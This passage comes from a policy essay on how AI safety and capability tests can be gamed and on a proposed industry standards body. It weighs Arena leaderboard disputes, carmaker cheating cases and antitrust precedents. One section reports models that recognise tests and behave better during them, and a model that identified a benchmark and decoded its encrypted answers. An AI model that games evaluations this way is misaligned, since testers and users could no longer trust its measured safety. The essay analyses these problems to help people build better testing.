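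Artificial Analysis could try something similar with the safety ranking it launched on 1 December 2026, which measures whether models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It could test every model on ten kinds of harmful request, publish the results for five chosen at random, and keep the other five secret for a year. If developers improved more on the published five, the publicity would be the likely cause. If they improved only on those five, that would suggest they were working on the score and neglecting everything else.

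## How a shared test can be gamed

A developer whose model improves only on the questions a tester publishes may be cheating, or may just have fixed the problems it was shown. The remedy depends on the cause. The threat of a fine can stop a company from submitting a doctored model, but it won't help if a model has learned, without anyone intending it, to behave better when a prompt looks like a test. A better test can help in both cases.

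Most measured cases of gaming in AI come from rankings of ability, which companies have competed over for longer than safety scores, but the same methods work on both.

### Testing many versions and publishing the best

Every test result includes some luck. A company that tests several versions of a model and publishes only the best result will tend to publish a lucky one.

Suppose a developer has N versions that are all equally good, with a true score of θ. Random error in the test has a standard deviation of σ, so version i scores θ + σZᵢ, where each Zᵢ is an independent draw from a standard bell curve. The expected published score is then

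θ + σ × E[max(Z₁, …, Z_N)].

Suppose a developer tests ten equally good versions of a model and publishes only the best score. If the errors in the scores are independent and normally distributed, each score has about a 93.3% chance of being less than 1.5 standard deviations too high. The chance that all ten scores stay below that level is 0.933¹⁰, or about one half, so the published score is more than 1.5 standard deviations too high about half the time. On average, the best score is 1.54 standard deviations too high with ten versions and 2.0 with 27. If the standard deviation is 15 rating points, a developer that tests 27 equally good versions can expect to publish a score that is 30 points too high.

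The size of σ depends on how much data the test collects. On Chatbot Arena, a public ranking now called Arena, a user types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model a strength π and assumes that model i beats model j with probability πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ). When two models are evenly matched, one rating point changes the chance of winning by about 0.14 percentage points. The standard deviation of a win rate near 50% is about 1.6 percentage points, or 11 rating points, after 1,000 votes and about 6 rating points after 3,000 votes.

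| Equal versions tested | Expected excess, in standard deviations | Points if σ = 15 | Points after 1,000 votes each | Points after 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 23 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 30 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 34 | 25 | 14 |

Developers do test this many versions. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined data on 2 million Arena votes, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find unreleased models, they also collected about 5,800 match-ups in early 2025 and examined the anonymous models' answers to questions about their identity. They traced 27 private versions to Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release (43 including those in Arena's separate image ranking) and ten to Google. They found none from academic labs.

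Many of the paper's authors work at Cohere, a developer with its own models on Arena. They began the study after noticing that Arena seemed to show one of Cohere's models less often than its rivals' models. The paper discloses this, and others can check the data or arithmetic behind most of its criticisms.

Singh and colleagues tried the method themselves. They submitted two copies of a small Cohere model without telling Arena that they were identical. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They then submitted two different candidates for a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

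Arena's operators replied in *Our Response* that the 17-point gap between the identical copies is ordinary noise because their margins of error overlap. They are right, as two identical models with margins that wide would differ by about 12 points on average. But the reply doesn't answer the objection, because a developer that can publish the higher-scoring copy benefits from this noise.

The operators have a stronger case about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated versions that differ in true quality, and their paper reports a gain of about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another. The two figures can't describe the same simulation, because the first implies a standard deviation of about 65 points between versions and the second about 27. In their technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators object that the result depends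 entirely on the spread in quality that Singh and colleagues chose. The operators ran their own simulation with identical models and found a gain of about 11 points after 50 versions and 3,000 votes each, close to the 14 in the table.

The note also distinguishes between picking a version that got lucky, which misleads everyone, and picking one that users really do prefer, which the operators consider part of a benchmark's job. The distinction is fair, but the developer learns only what Arena's users prefer, and a rival that submits a single version doesn't get the same help. Arena says that any developer can submit as many versions as its capacity allows, that it has published this policy since March 2024, and that it helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in early 2025. On this evidence, luck probably adds 10 to 25 points, which matters mainly because so many models have nearly the same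 rating.

The ranking can also go wrong without anyone gaming it. Singh and colleagues found that Arena had nearly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, though it officially listed only 47 as retired. In their simulation, one model beats another 90% of the time on an early mix of tasks and only 20% of the time on a later mix. If the second model is removed before the mix changes, the first is still credited with its early wins and avoids the later losses. Removing one simulated model this way changed the whole ranking.

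Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every private result and to limit each developer to a few private versions at a time, such as three. Arena did neither. Its rules, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still let a developer test several private versions and withdraw an unreleased model during testing. A developer can't stop the test of a public model once it has begun. Arena now lists retired models publicly, and it marks a score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model.

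New votes reduce this kind of error. Suppose the luckiest of 27 versions enters with 1,000 votes and a rating 22 points too high. If Arena then collects 2,000 new votes and averages them with the old ones, the excess falls to about 7 points. If Arena drops the old votes, the excess disappears.

A developer can game a shared safety test by submitting many versions of a model and picking the one that scores best. Suppose 27 versions each give in to 5% of attacks, and a tester tries 1,000 attacks on each. By chance, the best version will appear to give in to only about 3.6%. The tester can correct this by running a new set of attacks on the version the developer picks and publishing only the second result.

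### Sending the tester a special version

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 and advertised that an "experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on Arena, which put it in second place. The version people could download was different, and it ranked 32nd once Arena tested it, according to Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

Presentation probably accounted for part of the difference. The experimental version fell from second to fifth when Arena adjusted its ratings for the length and formatting of answers, The Decoder reported in *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*. Arena's operators released more than 2,000 of the match-ups for public review. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), they wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters.

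Meta used the word "experimental", so it had not completely hidden the difference, but a reader would reasonably have taken the score to describe the product. According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. His account makes this one of the clearer cases of deliberate gaming in AI.

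A mismatch between the tested model and the released one can also have a more innocent cause. OpenAI presented test results for its o3 model in December 2024 and released o3 the following April. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested the earlier version, said that the public o3 "is a different model" and that every version on sale used less computing power than the one it had tested (BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*). An OpenAI employee said the company had optimised the released model for speed and everyday use. That is a sensible way to prepare a product, but it meant the earlier scores no longer applied to the model on sale.

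Arena now requires a developer that shows a model before release to confirm in writing that it will release the identical model, and removes the model from the ranking if the two differ. The April 2026 rules, in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still let developers choose the standing instructions that a public model received during the test. An apparently newer version of the rules omits that permission, which closes a small loophole, since instructions written for voters could make an unmodified model behave like a customised one.

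A safety tester can check for substitution by opening an ordinary customer account after the release and repeating the test. If 2% of 1,000 attacks succeeded against the early version and 5% succeed against the released one, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The tester should use an account that the developer can't recognise, for the same reason that Euro NCAP buys its cars anonymously.

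Buying cars anonymously would not have caught Volkswagen, however, because every affected car on sale had the cheating software. Starting with model year 2009, the company sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States with software that detected emissions tests and turned on the full pollution controls only during them. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the cars met the standard in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides in normal driving.

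Researchers at West Virginia University found the excess by measuring emissions on the road. One vehicle exceeded the standard by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by 5 to 20 (WVU Today, *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles*, 2015). In September 2015, a week after it publicly accused Volkswagen, the EPA (2015) told all carmakers to expect extra tests under conditions that a car might meet in normal use. Varying the test conditions makes it harder for a car to recognise that it is being tested.

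Volkswagen agreed in January 2017 to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil penalties, on top of earlier settlements. Its software broke a specific law against defeat devices. No comparable law covered the Arena chatbot ranking, so Meta's penalty there was embarrassment. A voluntary tester can do little more than remove a model and tell people why.

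### Fixing only what the test measures

A company can submit its ordinary product, obey every rule and still get a score that makes the product look better than it is. American crash tests are a well-measured example. In 2012, IIHS introduced a frontal test in which cars hit a barrier at 40 miles per hour with only a quarter of the front end, always on the driver's side. By 2016, carmakers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of these then earned a good rating.

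IIHS researchers tested whether passengers were as well protected as drivers by crashing seven small SUVs on the passenger side. All seven had good driver-side ratings, but only the Hyundai Tucson performed well enough for a good rating on the passenger side. Three were acceptable, two were marginal and one, the Toyota RAV4, was poor (IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016)). The crash pushed the RAV4's structure up to 13 inches further into the cabin than the driver-side test had, and the passenger door opened. The difference was 10 inches in the Nissan Rogue.

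The RAV4 and the Rogue were visibly reinforced on one side only. The Subaru Forester and the Mazda CX-5 looked symmetrical with their bumper covers off but still protected the passenger less well than the driver. IIHS thought their makers had probably used stronger or thicker material on the driver's side. An inspector would have had to crash the car to discover this.

The researchers also ran an older test, with a 40% overlap, on the passenger side of two vehicles, and both did about as well as on the driver's side. Carmakers had protected both sides in this type of crash, which testers already ran on both sides. Many of these models are also sold in countries that drive on the left, where testers use the same 40% overlap on what Americans call the passenger side. Only IIHS ran the newer test, and it had tested only the driver's side.

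Every car has a driver, many have no passenger, and IIHS had encouraged carmakers to improve the driver's side first if that let them fix more models quickly, so it would be unfair to call this cheating. But a buyer who saw a good rating would probably have assumed it covered the whole front seat.

IIHS then began rating the passenger side. In the first round, 10 of 13 midsize cars earned a good rating, and none had the poor or marginal structure seen in some of the SUVs (IIHS's *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings* (2017)). IIHS required at least an acceptable passenger-side rating for its 2018 top award and, according to Automotive Fleet, a good one for 2019. Results were mixed for pickup trucks (AutoTrader.ca's *IIHS Rates Pickup Trucks in Passenger-Side Small Overlap Crashes* (2019)) and for a later group of small SUVs (Safe Home Alabama's *Good Ratings for Five Small SUVs in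 Passenger-Side Small Overlap Crash Test*).

| Passenger-side tests | Vehicles tested | Rated good |
|---|---|---|
| Research tests, 2016 | 7 small SUVs | 1 |
| First rated tests, October 2017 | 13 midsize cars | 10 |
| March 2019 | 11 pickups | 3 |
| A later round | 7 small SUVs | 5 |

The small SUVs are the best comparison, and they went from one in seven to five in seven. IIHS had not tested the passenger side of the midsize cars before, so they may have been better to begin with. Still, IIHS had said in 2016 that it was considering the new rating, and many of the 2017 cars had improved passenger airbags that seemed designed for it.

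AI developers have much more room than carmakers to fix only what testers measure, because a model can go wrong in far more ways than a car can crash. A gap like Claude's weakness to forbidden questions phrased in the past tense can arise without anyone planning it, whenever a developer trains a model on the attacks it knows about. A tester can look for such gaps by checking some requests that have never counted towards the score, as IIHS did with its seven SUVs. If the results are bad, the tester can add those requests to the score.

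### Seeing the questions early

Some developers can train on more of a test's questions than others. Arena sends each user's prompt to the two competing models, so a company that runs its own model sees every prompt sent to it. A developer whose model runs on somebody else's computers can request only a fifth of that model's data.

Arena also showed some companies' models much more often than others'. Singh and colleagues found that a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's match-ups, while the maximum for Reka, a small developer, was 3.3%. They estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often because users prefer them, and that open models account for 40.9% of the data by its own count. That is close to Singh and colleagues' estimates for open-weight and fully open-source models, which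 add up to 38.6%.

These prompts are useful because some of them recur. Of the prompts that Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, and about 9% did so with at most small changes. To measure the benefit, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model, varying only the amount of Arena data. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from Arena, with GPT-4o as the judge.

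| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

After training on Arena-style prompts, the model doubled its win rate on ArenaHard but got no better at general knowledge. Arena's operators objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge, so the result doesn't imply the same gain with human voters. This objection is good because, although ArenaHard's ranking of models closely matches Arena's, the match might not hold for a model trained on this kind of prompt. The experiment does show that a model can improve greatly on one test without improving on another. A developer could get this gain without intending to cheat, by training on its users' conversations.

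A developer can also get access to a test by funding it. In late 2024 Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing advanced models. The public learned that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark only after OpenAI reported an impressive score for o3 the following month. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems and had the solutions to all but a planned set of 50. Epoch needed permission from OpenAI to disclose OpenAI's involvement, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know who was paying.

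OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and its staff denied having used them to develop o3. No evidence has emerged that they did. But a developer could benefit from seeing the problems without training on them, for instance by collecting more material on the branches of mathematics they cover. A verbal promise is also a weak basis for comparing OpenAI with rivals who had never seen the problems.

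To address this, Epoch kept the solutions to 50 problems from OpenAI so that it could compare scores on those problems with scores on the rest. A comparison based on 50 problems can detect only large differences. If a model can solve 25% of the problems without early access, its score on 50 of them will vary by about 6 percentage points by chance, so a tester would need to see a gap of about 13 points before attributing it to early access. A developer that had gained 5 points from early access would almost certainly go undetected.

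OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the FrontierMath problem set. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the problems. A model that reproduces a wrong answer from the answer key has quite possibly seen the key, so such errors can help detect leaks.

MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium, designed its safety benchmark AILuminate to include secret questions. The first full version, launched in December 2024, uses 24,000 prompts in 12 categories of hazard, such as weapons, self-harm and hate. Developers can practise on half of the prompts, and MLCommons keeps the other half secret for the official grade. It also withholds the software that judges the answers, so that developers can't tune a model to score well with that particular software.

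MLCommons grades each model against a reference built from openly available models. A model rated "good" gives unsafe answers 0.5 to 1.5 times as often as the reference, while one rated "excellent" gives them to fewer than 0.1% of prompts. Because the grades are broad and the test has 12,000 questions, developers gain much less from submitting many versions. If 27 versions all have a true failure rate of 1%, the lowest measured rate will still be about 0.8%, which changes the grade only if the true rate was already close to a boundary.

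Practice prompts can still teach a developer what kind of question to expect. That is useful if the model also becomes safer with real users, but the hidden half of the questions is too similar to the practice half to show whether it does. Hidden questions also leak with use, because the developer of a closed model receives every question the tester asks. If the tester drew 1,000 of 12,000 hidden questions at random each time, a developer that kept copies would have seen about half of them after eight tests. The tester therefore needs the developer to promise to delete the questions, and also needs a steady supply of new ones.

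### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect an emissions test, but a language model may learn to detect a safety test by itself. Test prompts often look artificial, with a neat moral dilemma or a conveniently placed password, and the text used to train the model includes discussions of AI safety tests. If training then rewards good behaviour mostly in settings that resemble tests, the model may learn to behave well when it recognises one.

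Suppose a model misbehaves 5% of the time when it takes a situation to be real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of the tests, testers will see it misbehave only 1% of the time. They would see the same rate from a much safer model that never recognises a test and misbehaves 1% of the time in real situations too.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models can tell tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts drawn from both. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for human judges. Recognising a test is harmless in itself, and the result doesn't show that Gemini behaved any better when it recognised one.

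By early 2026 the problem had begun to interfere with testing before release. Apollo Research examined an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and found no severe misbehaviour, but it declined to give a formal assessment because the model so often mentioned that it might be in a test. Anthropic reported this in the model's safety document. Apollo was right to decline, because readers would have learned very little from a favourable report about how the model behaves outside tests.

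A model that recognizes a test can also score higher than its ability warrants. In March 2026, Anthropic described how Opus 4.6 had handled BrowseComp, a public test with 1,266 questions that require difficult web searches. On two questions, the model guessed that it was being tested, worked out which test it was, then found the encrypted answers online and decoded them. Anthropic had not asked it to do this. METR likewise found that OpenAI agents in a July 2026 evaluation tried to learn how the scoring worked.

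No public evidence shows that any AI developer has deliberately trained a model to spot tests, the way Volkswagen programmed cars to detect emissions tests. Outsiders would find it hard to tell a company that did this from one whose model learned to spot tests by accident. For example, OpenAI trained o3 against scheming to try to make it more honest, but the training may have partly taught the model to recognise tests.

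Testers can make tests harder for a model to recognise by building them from real conversations and software projects. They can also compare the results with how the model behaves after release, although this comes too late to prevent the first accident. In 2025 Anthropic researchers tried a more direct method. They suppressed the internal signals that Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to use to recognise tests, and the model then misbehaved somewhat more often. This method works only if researchers find the right signals, and it requires access to the model's internals, which embedded assessors could have but an outsider with an ordinary customer account could not.

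## Testing and standards bodies run by the competitors themselves

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up their own organisation, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), to write safety standards for the most advanced models. It may also test them. Developers know better than anyone how their models fail and how a company could game a test, so they could write unusually good standards. They could also write standards that require no extra work from them or a lot from their competitors.

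### How a federal plan became a private one

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). AI companies would pay most of the new body's costs. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

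The body would set benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier models, whatever country they come from and whether or not their weights are public. At first, developers would voluntarily share those models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. Models below the threshold would be exempt. Hassabis also wanted the body to be able to coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough.

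This plan would be easiest to game in its early stages. Developers would help design the first tests, and the body would write its own secret tests only once it had the expertise. Because "up to 30 days" is a maximum, a developer could also comply by handing over its model three days before launch.

Hassabis wanted the body running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI called the idea "thoughtful" and that Elon Musk thought it a good starting point. But the companies' leaders disagreed about how much power the government should have. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency that could block a release from the first day, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground aircraft, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*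 (2026). Altman preferred an international forum modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

The White House considered its own version, a body under SEC supervision that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to plan, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Kahn. The plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it, according to 李 in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that their discussions had already begun before Amodei's public call in September for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing.

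The private version leaves out the most important part of Hassabis's plan, in which the government would eventually keep models that failed the tests off the American market. Three companies can promise not to release such a model, but they can't stop a fourth company from releasing one.

### What SAFA would do

The working group has discussed having SAFA support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, turn the companies' existing voluntary promises into specific practices, and set qualifications for independent auditors.

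The rules on incidents could be useful quickly. If they had been in place when the accidents happened in Irregular's tests, for example, one body would have received all four companies' reports and could have noticed the connection much sooner.

Common safety practices could also replace promises that depend on what rivals do. If rival developers shared a minimum standard, OpenAI would have less reason to use the clause in its framework that lets it relax its safeguards when a competitor's are weaker.

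Certifying auditors is important because it determines who may examine the developers. SAFA would also start late, so its first task may be to certify auditors its founders have already hired under the White House Accord.

The working group has not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. Some members think CAISI lacks the resources to test increasingly complex models and want tests in addition to CAISI's. 李 reports that nobody has decided how SAFA and CAISI would divide the work. A developer with two possible testers could use the easier one and cite its certificate, unless buyers and officials knew the difference.

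Membership is also unsettled. The working group doesn't expect to assess Meta or many open-source developers in the first round, though it could cover them later if their models become capable enough. SAFA itself would set that threshold. Stan (2026) noted in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that SAFA's enforcement powers were also unknown.

The three companies have reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI until June 2026, about becoming chief executive, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). The working group has also considered Beth Barnes, who runs METR, as a possible scientific adviser, though it had not contacted everyone on its list. Barnes would bring expertise, but she would also be advising a body that sets the qualifications for METR and its competitors.

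No launch, charter or chief executive for SAFA had become public by early December 2026, so most of what outsiders know about it comes from unnamed people who spoke to The Information in September.

### FINRA and the Frontier Model Forum

AI developers already have a joint organisation, the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. It publishes guidance on safety methods. Its founders and several philanthropists committed more than $10 million to a fund for independent safety research, according to The Decoder. In March 2025 all its members signed an agreement to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying abilities in their models. The Forum doesn't grade or punish its members.

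| | FINRA | Frontier Model Forum | SAFA as planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for most firms that sell securities to the public | Voluntary | Undecided |
| Government supervisor | The SEC | None | None |
| Main work | Writing rules, licensing, inspecting and disciplining firms | Research, guidance and information sharing | Standards, incident reports and certifying auditors; perhaps testing |
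| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | None | Not announced |

FINRA's authority comes from Congress, which first provided for associations of this kind in 1938. A brokerage that deals with the public generally has to belong, so expulsion can end its business. The SEC approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its decisions. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage before the SEC had reviewed the case, so even FINRA can't expel a member entirely on its own authority. Copying FINRA's rulebook would give SAFA none of these powers, and an AI developer that SAFA expelled could keep selling its models.

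Critics call FINRA too lenient. FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted", but Kahn reports that it labelled none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises lawyers in securities disputes, counted at least 13 that it thought deserved the label, though its clients have some interest in finding fault with FINRA. Criticism from Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, is harder to dismiss. He said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine of several million dollars than to follow the rules properly.

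This is discouraging for SAFA. FINRA's members fund it, but the government supervises it and public members outnumber industry members on its board. An AI body without either protection would depend even more on the goodwill of the companies it oversees. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, accepted the practical case for starting with a voluntary body but told reporters that it needed a clear plan for becoming compulsory.

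In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy propose splitting the work between separate institutions. AI companies would not fund the writing of standards. They would pay for shared testing equipment and software, while institutions with a record of public service would run the tests. Every company would also sign a multiyear agreement tying its funding to access to its models, including models it uses only internally.

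Tying the two together is a good idea, because METR and CAISI both depend on access that a developer can withdraw. A company would then have to break a public contract to shut out a tester that criticised it. But someone has to provide the independent funding, and Nguyen and colleagues don't name a source. The companies also have little reason to pay for an organisation whose standards they can't influence, unless a government or a large group of customers insists on it.

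### When competitors agree to do less

In the earlier payoff table, competition leads both labs to spend 2 on extra safety work, because a lab that does it alone takes business worth 3 from the other. Now suppose the labs' representatives on a committee of their standards body agree that the extra work is unnecessary.

| | Lab A's profit | Lab B's profit | Who does the extra work |
|---|---|---|---|
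| No pact | −2 | −2 | Both |
| Both keep the pact | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| A breaks the pact | +1 | −3 | Only A |

Each lab gains 2 from the pact, and everyone exposed to their models is less safe. A lab could gain 1 by breaking the pact and doing the extra work, but that work wins customers only if it improves the lab's score on the shared test, which the other lab can also see. The other lab would go back to doing the work at the next release, and both labs would lose 2 at each release from then on. If a lab values profit at the next release at a fraction *d* of profit today, breaking the pact gains it 1 now and loses it 2*d*/(1 − *d*) in later releases. The pact therefore holds whenever *d* is more than one third, and most companies value next year's profits far more highly than that. The public test that lets labs compete on safety also helps them enforce an agreement not to compete on it.

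The US Justice Department accused carmakers of something very similar in January 1969, when it sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, the Automobile Manufacturers Association. It alleged that the companies had conspired since 1953 to avoid competing over pollution controls. They had agreed to share patents on this equipment without charge, which could have spread good ideas quickly. But according to the government, they also agreed to wait and introduce new equipment on the same date, so none of them gained by developing it early.

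The complaint gave examples of the delays. The first involved a device that sends gases leaking past an engine's pistons back into the engine to burn. The government said the carmakers could have fitted it to cars nationwide for the 1962 model year but agreed to wait until 1963. It said that in 1964 they agreed to tell California they couldn't fit exhaust controls before the 1967 model year. California then approved four devices from independent manufacturers, which triggered a legal requirement for exhaust controls on 1966 models. The carmakers soon found they could meet the earlier date with their own equipment.

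The companies settled in the autumn of 1969 with a consent decree, a court order that both sides accept without a trial. They admitted nothing and paid no fine. The decree barred them from conspiring to hold back pollution controls and from exchanging confidential information about the technology, and it made them license existing patents for free. No court tested the evidence, so the allegations remain unproven. Still, independent suppliers broke the deadlock in California. AI developers would likewise find it harder to claim that a safeguard was impossible if outside researchers could show it working.

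European regulators proved a later case against Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group. Modern diesel cars can spray AdBlue, a urea solution, into the exhaust to turn harmful nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. Using more AdBlue cleans the exhaust better but requires a larger tank or more frequent refills, which drivers dislike. Engineers from the three companies met regularly between 2009 and 2014 and agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks, how far a car should travel between refills, and its average AdBlue consumption.

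In July 2021, the European Commission found that Volkswagen, BMW and Daimler had broken competition law. They had the technology to clean exhaust better than the law required, and by coordinating they removed the risk that one of them would use it to win customers. The Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission had never before treated collusion over technical development alone as a cartel.

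The Commission accepted some of the engineers' joint work. It told the companies they could standardise the opening through which drivers add AdBlue, discuss quality standards for the fluid, and jointly develop a software platform for dosing it, none of which stopped a carmaker from building a cleaner car.

AI developers could use the same distinction. They can safely share test software, agree on a format for incident reports, or set a minimum that any member may exceed. An agreement to cap outside testing at two weeks, or not to advertise safeguards that exceed the standard, would look much more like the AdBlue case. Even a minimum deserves some suspicion if every member already meets it when it is published and nobody ever raises it.

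Governments measured the carmakers' exhaust against legal limits. AI has few comparable limits, so outsiders would find it harder to tell that a standard was too weak. Enforcement is also slow. The Commission's decision came almost seven years after the AdBlue meetings ended, while leading AI developers replace their best models within months.

### When a standard keeps competitors out

Companies can also use a demanding standard against a rival. In the early 1970s, a small American firm called Hydrolevel sold a device that cut off the fuel to a boiler, after a short delay, when the water ran low. The market leader, McDonnell & Miller, made a device that worked without a delay. Boiler safety in the United States depended heavily on a code written by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), and a McDonnell & Miller vice-president was vice-chairman of the committee that interpreted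 the part covering these devices.

McDonnell & Miller's officials worked with the committee's chairman on a letter asking ASME whether a delay was acceptable. The chairman then prepared ASME's reply, which suggested it was not. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen showed customers the reply as evidence that Hydrolevel's device was unsafe. ASME later issued a correction, but Hydrolevel never recovered and sold what was left of its business for salvage.

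Hydrolevel sued, and in 1982 the Supreme Court held, six to three, that ASME itself was liable under antitrust law for what its volunteers had done in its name, even though ASME had gained nothing. The ruling gives any standards body a strong reason to watch its committees, including how they interpret existing standards. A single letter interpreting the code was enough for McDonnell & Miller to harm Hydrolevel, without any change to the code itself. AI standards will need constant interpretation because a phrase like "adequate safeguards" can be read in many ways, so a developer's employee should never help decide whether a competitor's model meets the standard.

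NSS Labs, an American company, tested security products and published the results, sometimes against the makers' wishes. In September 2018 it sued the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), an industry group that includes software companies and testers, along with CrowdStrike, Symantec and ESET. AMTSO had adopted a testing standard that included notifying the makers in advance. NSS Labs alleged that the companies had agreed to boycott testers who didn't follow the standard, and that some used their licence terms to forbid tests without permission. AMTSO answered that its standard was voluntary and made testing fairer.

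NSS Labs settled with CrowdStrike in May 2019, dropped the rest of the case that December, and closed in 2020. No court decided whether the companies had organised a boycott, so the suit is not evidence that AMTSO did anything illegal. Giving companies notice of a test can be reasonable, since it lets them catch a faulty setup before wrong results come out, but it can also give them time to prepare.

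SAFA would face the same accusation if it certified auditors and its members then refused to work with anyone else. An evaluator that published a harsh report could lose its certificate and with it most of its possible clients. It would help if people who don't work for developers decided on certification and gave written reasons, if evaluators could appeal the loss of a certificate, and if members promised not to use the standard as an excuse to block tests by others.

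### Whether testing costs favour large developers

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, has accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs rules but wrote, "The dispute is over who writes them", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Cohere competes with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so Gomez has a commercial interest in the dispute.

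A fixed cost per test can burden small developers more than large ones. Suppose testing and certifying a model costs $5 million. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion that releases five models a year would spend $25 million, or about 0.1% of its revenue. A developer with annual revenue of $100 million that releases two would spend $10 million, or 10%. The large company would hardly notice the cost, so it might support an even more expensive test.

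The argument is weaker for the companies that a frontier standard would cover. If a developer has spent $200 million building a model, a $5 million test adds only 2.5% to the cost. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, which would protect most start-ups and university groups. Several of the main open-weight developers, such as Meta and Alibaba, are also very large companies.

Open-weight developers have some problems that money won't solve. Anyone can modify a model after downloading it, and it isn't clear who should pay to test thousands of modified versions. Other companies can also sell access to an open model without paying its developer, so the developer may earn little from a model it has to pay to test. Still, there is a fair safety reason to test open-weight models more thoroughly before release, even though this adds to the burden, because nobody can recall published weights,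 whereas the developer of a closed model can fix or withdraw it if it proves dangerous.

An exemption may help small companies less than it appears to. Hassabis expects the label "Frontier Lab" to carry prestige. If hospitals and banks begin to ask every supplier for a SAFA certificate, a company whose models are exempt will not have one. Smaller developers should at least be able to opt in, at a fee based on their revenue.

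The early exclusion of Meta and open-source developers has a similar drawback. They would escape the first assessments but miss the period when SAFA writes its basic rules, which may later apply to them. Meta is partly responsible for its exclusion because it refused to join a coordinated effort. Developers that nobody invited have a stronger complaint. A seat for them on the drafting committees matters more than a temporary exemption. Hassabis's proposal to put open-source representatives on the board would partly meet that need.

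### What developers gain by cooperating

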